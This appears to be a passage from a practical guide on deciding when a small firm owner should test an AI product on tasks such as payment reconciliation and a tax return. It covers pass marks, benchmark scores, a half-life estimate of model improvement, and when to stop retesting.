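The reconciliation has a stricter pass mark because she can't spot a missing payment without doing the work again. Even five complete lists out of five are limited evidence, since a product with a true success rate of 80% would manage that about a third of the time. She should therefore keep checking by hand at first. Those two months of real work also count as tests, and they take little extra effort because she would have reconciled them anyway.

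The tax return is expensive to test and the benefit comes once a year, so the time to test is just before the firm renews its accountant's contract. She needs about a one-in-three chance of success to justify a test under the rule for deciding whether a release is worth testing. With a half-life of 36 months, that chance is 21% after one year and 37% after two, so she should normally skip one renewal and test before the next.

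Other people's tests can also save her money. The best model passes only 10.8% of the professional assignments in Surge AI's tax benchmark. Those assignments may be harder than her firm's return, so the score isn't an estimate of how likely a model is to get her return right. But she has little reason to spend $1,500 on a test while the score is that low. If it rose to 60%, she would have reason to test a year early.

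### When to stop

Once the model passes a task, she no longer needs to check whether it has gained the ability. She moves the task to a shorter list of things the firm relies on, and reruns one known case from time to time to catch a regression.

She can stop retesting a failed task when the firm no longer needs it, or when another tool does it well enough that a second would add little. She should also stop if the obstacle lies outside the product. If the law requires a qualified person to sign a document, a better model won't change that, and she should wait for news about the law instead.

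Repeated failure alone is a reason to test less often, but seldom a reason to stop. When a test is expensive, it may be years before the chance of success is high enough to justify the cost. The tester can keep such a task on the list without a date and note what would prompt a retest, such as a new training method, a tool that supplies what was missing, or a published success on similar work.
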